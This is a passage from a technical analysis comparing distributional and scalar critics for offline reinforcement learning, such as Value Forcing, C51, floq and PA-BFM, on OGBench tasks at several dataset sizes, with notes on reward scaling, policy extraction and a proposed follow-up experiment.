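|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Forcing | 48 | 54 | 53 | 57 |
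| QC (scalar) | 43 | 44 | 45 | 52 |
| C51 | 39 | 47 | 51 | 52 |
| IQN | 39 | 48 | 50 | 48 |
| Value Flows | 36 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| FlowCritic | 34 | 34 | 32 | 31 |
| PCBF | 29 | 26 | 23 | 23 |
| floq (mean only) | 13 | 19 | 19 | 16 |

All three earlier distributional flow critics did worse than the scalar one with 10% of the data and with all of it, although Value Flows did slightly better than the scalar critic with amounts in between. Modelling the distribution with a flow therefore doesn't help by itself.

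Value Forcing led at every dataset size, but these results don't show that its advantage over the scalar critic, QC, grows as data becomes scarce. It led by 5 points on both the full dataset and 10% of it, as both methods lost 9 points. Almost all of the gap at 10% came from cube-triple, where Value Forcing scored 78 and QC 59. QC did slightly better on puzzle-4x4, and both scored 0 on HumanoidMaze-giant. The researchers also favoured recorded runs with higher average rewards when they made the smaller datasets, so these were not random samples. Even the smallest had about 10 million transitions.

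The case for limited data is stronger in the implicit versions, which follow IQL and train only on recorded actions:

| Critic | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Forcing | 43 | 61 | 66 | 65 |
| QC (scalar) | 25 | 38 | 51 | 62 |
| C51 | 26 | 39 | 58 | 66 |
| IQN | 27 | 46 | 57 | 61 |

Here Value Forcing's lead over the scalar critic grew from 3 points with all the data to 18 with a tenth of it. The researchers tuned the expectile for Value Forcing but not for QC. That tuning can't explain the gaps on cube-triple and puzzle-4x4, where both methods used an expectile of 0.9. With a tenth of the data, Value Forcing scored 65 against QC's 36 on cube-triple and 61 against 38 on puzzle-4x4.

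Two other design choices had larger effects than most differences between critics. One is that Value Forcing multiplies every reward by 1 − γ, which keeps returns on about the same scale as single rewards. Without this scaling, returns can reach −16,000 when γ = 0.999 and rewards lie between −16 and 0, and the flow has to map noise with a standard deviation of 1 to values that large. On four cube-triple and puzzle-4x4 tasks, removing the scaling cut Value Forcing's success rate from 86% to 11%.

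The settings for Value Flows and PCBF use the unscaled range, so some of Value Forcing's lead over them may come from the scale of the rewards rather than from its corrected equation. C51 also uses the unscaled range, but it averaged about 85% on the same four tasks with the full dataset. Its softmax outputs probabilities, so it doesn't have to produce such large numbers directly.

The other choice is policy extraction. Replacing rejection sampling with a trained actor cut Value Forcing's success by 44%. Floq used such an actor in these experiments, so its low scores are hard to compare with the rest. Those scores don't show that a flow trained on the mean is a bad critic, and they conflict with earlier results cited by Agrawalla and colleagues, in which floq beat both C51 and IQN.

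C51's position changed just as much. It scored 0 on both cube-triple and puzzle-4x4 in the Value Flows paper, but 86 and 100 in the November tests with the full datasets. In those tests it also matched or beat Value Flows on average at every dataset size. Both studies paired C51 with rejection sampling, but the later one used much more data and chose actions in sequences of five. C51's near-zero scores in the Value Flows paper therefore reflect that paper's set-up, and comparisons based on them exaggerate the advantage of flows.

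C51 had no consistent advantage over the scalar critic on these OGBench tasks. On six tasks from OCBench, a newer benchmark, it did much better:

| Critic | 25% of data | 100% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Value Forcing | 67 | 92 |
| C51 | 58 | 91 |
| Value Flows | 60 | 85 |
| QC (scalar) | 45 | 62 |

With all the data, C51 almost matched Value Forcing, so most of this gain doesn't require a flow. But the comparison has no HL-Gauss critic, which would use a cross-entropy loss without modelling the return distribution, so C51's lead over QC could come from its loss alone.

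### What the March comparison tested

The March experiment showed that floq doesn't need a return distribution to work well. It is weaker evidence that a well-learned distribution wouldn't help, because its distributional version used FlowCritic's kind of target, which Zheng and colleagues later found to produce distributions that are too narrow. That version also kept settings chosen for floq, which may not suit a distributional target.

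That version also had noisier targets, because floq averages several next returns while the distributional version uses one. Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching (PA-BFM), the method of Li and colleagues, suggests that this noise matters. It works as follows:

1. Draw eight possible returns for a recorded step.
2. Pick one at random and mix it with noise to get a point on a path.
3. Calculate how likely each of the eight returns was to have produced that point.
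4. Train the velocity towards the average of the eight directions, weighted by these probabilities.

For example, suppose the sampled returns are 1 and −1, and the point is 0.2 at t = 0.5. The velocities towards the two returns are 1.6 and −2.4. With standard normal noise, the first return is more likely and gets a weight of 0.69, so the target velocity, which is the weighted average, is about 0.36. Li and colleagues prove that averaging this way leaves the average target unchanged and never makes it noisier. In controlled tests, using eight returns instead of one cut the target's mean squared error by about 80%.

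Going from one return to eight also improved the policies, raising success on two OGBench tasks from 13.8% to 44% and from 17% to 51%. With the same policy extraction, PA-BFM scored 79 on cube-double, against 69 for Value Flows and 71 for PCBF. On puzzle-4x4 it scored 52, against 27 and 30. A distributional critic trained on single samples can therefore perform far worse than it would with several.

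These gains don't show that modelling the distribution works better than modelling only the mean, because the comparison doesn't include floq. The closest test gave all eight directions equal weight, which points every sample towards the average return. PA-BFM beat this version by about 20 percentage points on two tasks. But the equal-weight version still starts from a point that mixes noise with one particular return. Late in the flow, that point may be far from the average with little time left to reach it, so the target velocity can become very large. Floq avoids this by mixing the noise with the average instead.

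Zheng and colleagues found, however, that Value Forcing did about as well on four tasks with a single integration step as with ten. With accurate velocities, a single step sends every starting value to the mean, since the velocity at t = 0 is the mean minus the starting value. For the risky action, every sample would be 11, and none would show the loss. The policy's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on generating the full spread of returns. Repeated correction during integration can't explain it either, but the critic still trained on velocities at every time t, which may have improved its features.

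A decisive experiment would compare Value Forcing with a version that learns only the mean. At each time t, this version would replace the next state's samples with t times their mean return plus (1 − t) times standard normal noise. Both critics would use the same network, reward scaling, policy extraction and number of samples, and would be tuned equally. Researchers would also compare the predicted distributions with measured returns to check that the distributional critic had not collapsed.

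The tasks should include some with random outcomes, such as OGBench's teleport mazes. If the distributional critic did better even on deterministic tasks, it would probably be because its targets help the network train. If it did better only in the teleport mazes, the randomness of the returns would be a better explanation. If the twin did equally well on both kinds of task, there would be no reason to use the distributional version for an agent that maximises the mean.
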